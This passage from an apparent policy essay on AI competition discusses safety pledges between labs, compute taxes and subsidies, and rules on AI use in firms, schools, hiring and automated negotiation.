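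Companies may also sign once they know their positions. With a lead of 0.2, the same enmity and d at 0.4, a pledge of 71 per cent is enough for full safety. The leader's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.57. But a leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway loses by signing, which is a good reason to collect signatures early. Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to leave the scheme later.

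However, d could be close to 1. A company that cares only about its own profits gets as little from a rival's donation as from a disaster, so the pledge does nothing to slow it down. A government could instead tax windfall profits, which would not require anyone to volunteer. But the tax would make losing more bearable only if the losers valued what the government did with the money.

### Making speed more expensive

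A tax on computing power would slow every lab that paid it, without changing which lab is ahead. But it would also slow safety research, which needs computing power too. Suppose a lab's budget buys 100 units of computing power, and the lab uses 95 to make its models more capable and 5 for safety. If a tax doubles the price and the lab keeps the same split, it can afford 47.5 and 2.5. The project takes twice as long, but the lab does no more safety research in total than before.

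If the tax applies only to capability research, the lab can still buy 5 units for safety. It now has twice as long to use them, so it does twice as much safety research before the system is ready. Subsidising safety has a similar aim, but the lab could accept the subsidy, cut its own safety budget and spend the savings on speed. To prevent this, the government would have to make the subsidy depend on what the lab already spends.

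Either policy gives a lab a reason to call ordinary research "safety", and some work is both. A tax on all large training runs would be easier to verify, because these need data centres that are hard to hide, but it would also apply to safety work. With only a few firms, either tax could increase the risk, as fewer resources do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Labs could also avoid a tax by training in a country without one, unless governments taxed models trained abroad when companies sold them at home.

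### Rules for companies that use AI, and for individuals

Rules are often easier to write for companies that only use AI, because their competitors are usually in the same country or profession. If every law firm had to have a lawyer check each contract, no firm could undercut the others by skipping the check. Regulators can easily verify that a lawyer signed a contract, but not that the lawyer read it carefully, so the rule should probably also make the lawyer liable for mistakes. Liability works better here than for frontier developers, because a firm or its insurer can usually pay for the harm from a bad contract.

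Other kinds of competition need different rules, such as batch processing of orders on stock exchanges or a tax on automated tasks. A general limit on business use of AI would be much harder to justify, because most such use doesn't make anyone else worse off.

A school can make the rule for schoolwork, and that may be enough for parents who would hold back if other families did. The school can't easily check what happens at home, but it can base more of the grade on supervised exams. Students also compete with those at other schools for university places, so the exam boards would need a common rule too.

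Employers can solve part of the problem in hiring by testing applicants in person, without waiting for a law. The problem is harder to solve in bargaining, because the people in Anthropic's market hardly noticed when a weaker agent got them a worse deal. A government could require companies whose AI negotiates with consumers to show what other customers recently paid for the same thing. A buyer could then recognise a bad offer without paying for a better agent.
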